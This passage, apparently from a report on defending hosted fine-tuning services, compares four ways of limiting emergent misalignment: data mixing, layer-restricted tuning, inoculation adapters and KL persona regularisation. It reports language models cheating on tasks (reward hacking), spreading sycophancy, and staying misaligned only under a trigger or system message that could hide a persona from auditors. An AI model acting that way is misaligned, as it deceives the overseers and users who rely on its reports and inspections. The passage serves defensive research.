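A shift may still exist when it is no longer statistically significant. The experiments on conditional misalignment showed that mixing can leave a model misaligned only when a trigger is present.

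Mixing in generic data also makes the tuned model harder to inspect. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of generic web text, the readable trace largely disappeared and none of their agents could reliably identify what the training was for. A provider that added generic data to every job would weaken one of its own tests. It could first tune a temporary copy on the customer's file alone and inspect that, but this would require a second training run and miss any behaviour that emerges only from the mixture.

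Mixing also makes fine-tuning less effective for honest customers. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, it made the models learn their intended facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. If a company wanted a distinctive assistant, mixing would probably weaken the assistant's character too.

### Tuning only the later layers

A provider can also restrict which parts of the model the training changes. Mukherjee and colleagues tuned either a model's first three layers or its last three, and compared how strongly unsafe behaviour on other subjects rises with unsafe behaviour on the training subject (the slope of the probit relation described earlier).

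For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 after tuning the first three layers and 0.37 after tuning the last three. It was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of subjects. Tuning the last layers also reduced the spread compared with tuning the whole model, lowering the slope by a median of 0.28 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Changing the size of the low-rank correction or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) altered the slope by at most 0.13.

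This would suit a hosted service because the provider can apply it without changing the customer's data. The model can still learn the behaviour on the subject it is trained on, so a company that wants a specialist assistant might lose little.

But it did not work for sycophancy. Whichever layers the researchers tuned, sycophancy spread to other subjects almost as strongly as it appeared on the training subject. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. A political outlook or a snobbish manner could behave like either of the two traits they tested, and their experiments don't show which.

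### Training with a temporary adapter

Riché and colleagues try to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait by supplying that trait during training. They do this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be attached to a model and removed.

In one method, researchers first train an "inoculation adapter" on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They then freeze this adapter and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns from the actual training file. After training, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second one. Because the inoculation adapter already gives the model the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it.

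In one experiment, researchers tried to teach a model French without causing broad misalignment, using a training file that contained dangerous sports advice in French. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat examples whose answers they had rewritten to be misaligned. The final model was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting, and it used French about as reliably.

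Riché and colleagues tested nine combinations of models and traits. On average, their adapters offered the best trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The basic version of the adapters also produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. It also worked for hate speech, where inoculation prompting failed because safety-trained models refuse to produce hate speech when asked.

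The provider needs to know which trait to suppress and have examples of it, but those examples can cover different subjects from the customer's file. A provider might therefore be able to defend against persona-pattern data by training an inoculation adapter on openly extremist answers and attaching it whenever a customer tunes a model on political or business material. Ideally, the model would learn the customer's style without the extreme opinions. This was not among the nine combinations tested, and it might fail if the model can't easily separate the style from the opinions. In general, the methods that suppressed unwanted traits most strongly also preserved less of what training was meant to teach.

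### Protecting the default persona

Zhao and colleagues take a more direct approach with persona-preserving regularisation, which penalises training for changing a reference persona, such as the model's default one. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A training objective of this kind has the general form

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\sum_{w} p_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)}{p_\theta(w \mid x)}\right]$$

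The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $p_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)$ is the reference persona's probability for the next token $w$ after text $x$, and $p_\theta(w \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model in training. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose only two next words are possible and the reference persona gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.002 if training moves these to 88% and 12%, and about 0.37 if it moves them to 50% each. Small changes add almost nothing to the penalty, while a new personality that changes many answers adds a lot.

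Zhao and colleagues tested the method in reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat on their tasks. The penalty cut the rate of reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system message they tried, and the models kept their accuracy gains from training.

That result may not carry over to a persona-pattern file. A model in reinforcement learning can earn its reward by solving the task honestly, so the penalty can steer it towards doing so. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer dictates every answer, and each one carries the persona. Zhao and colleagues report that the penalty in this kind of training confined the learned behaviour to its training context. If the training file uses a particular system message, the model could still show the persona under that message but look normal without it. The provider would then have turned the message into a trigger that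 the customer could use in its product.

Riché and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, using neutral examples to keep the tuned model close to the original. It performed worst overall among the methods they compared. Their test was demanding in a different way, because it required one trait to spread to new subjects and another to disappear. A penalty on all changes can't easily separate the two. A provider has the same difficulty when a customer wants an assistant to sound sarcastic on every subject without acquiring extreme opinions.

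Setting the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, involves a similar trade-off. If $\lambda$ is too high, a games company that wants a sarcastic assistant may get back much the same polite one it started with. If it is too low, an unwanted persona can get through as easily as the sarcastic one. A provider could let customers describe the character they want in a system message, train the model with that message in place, and protect the default persona when it is absent. The games company would get its sarcastic assistant, and an auditor could compare the model's behaviour with the description. But the auditor would have to test the model with that system message in place, including on subjects that neither the description nor the training file mentions.
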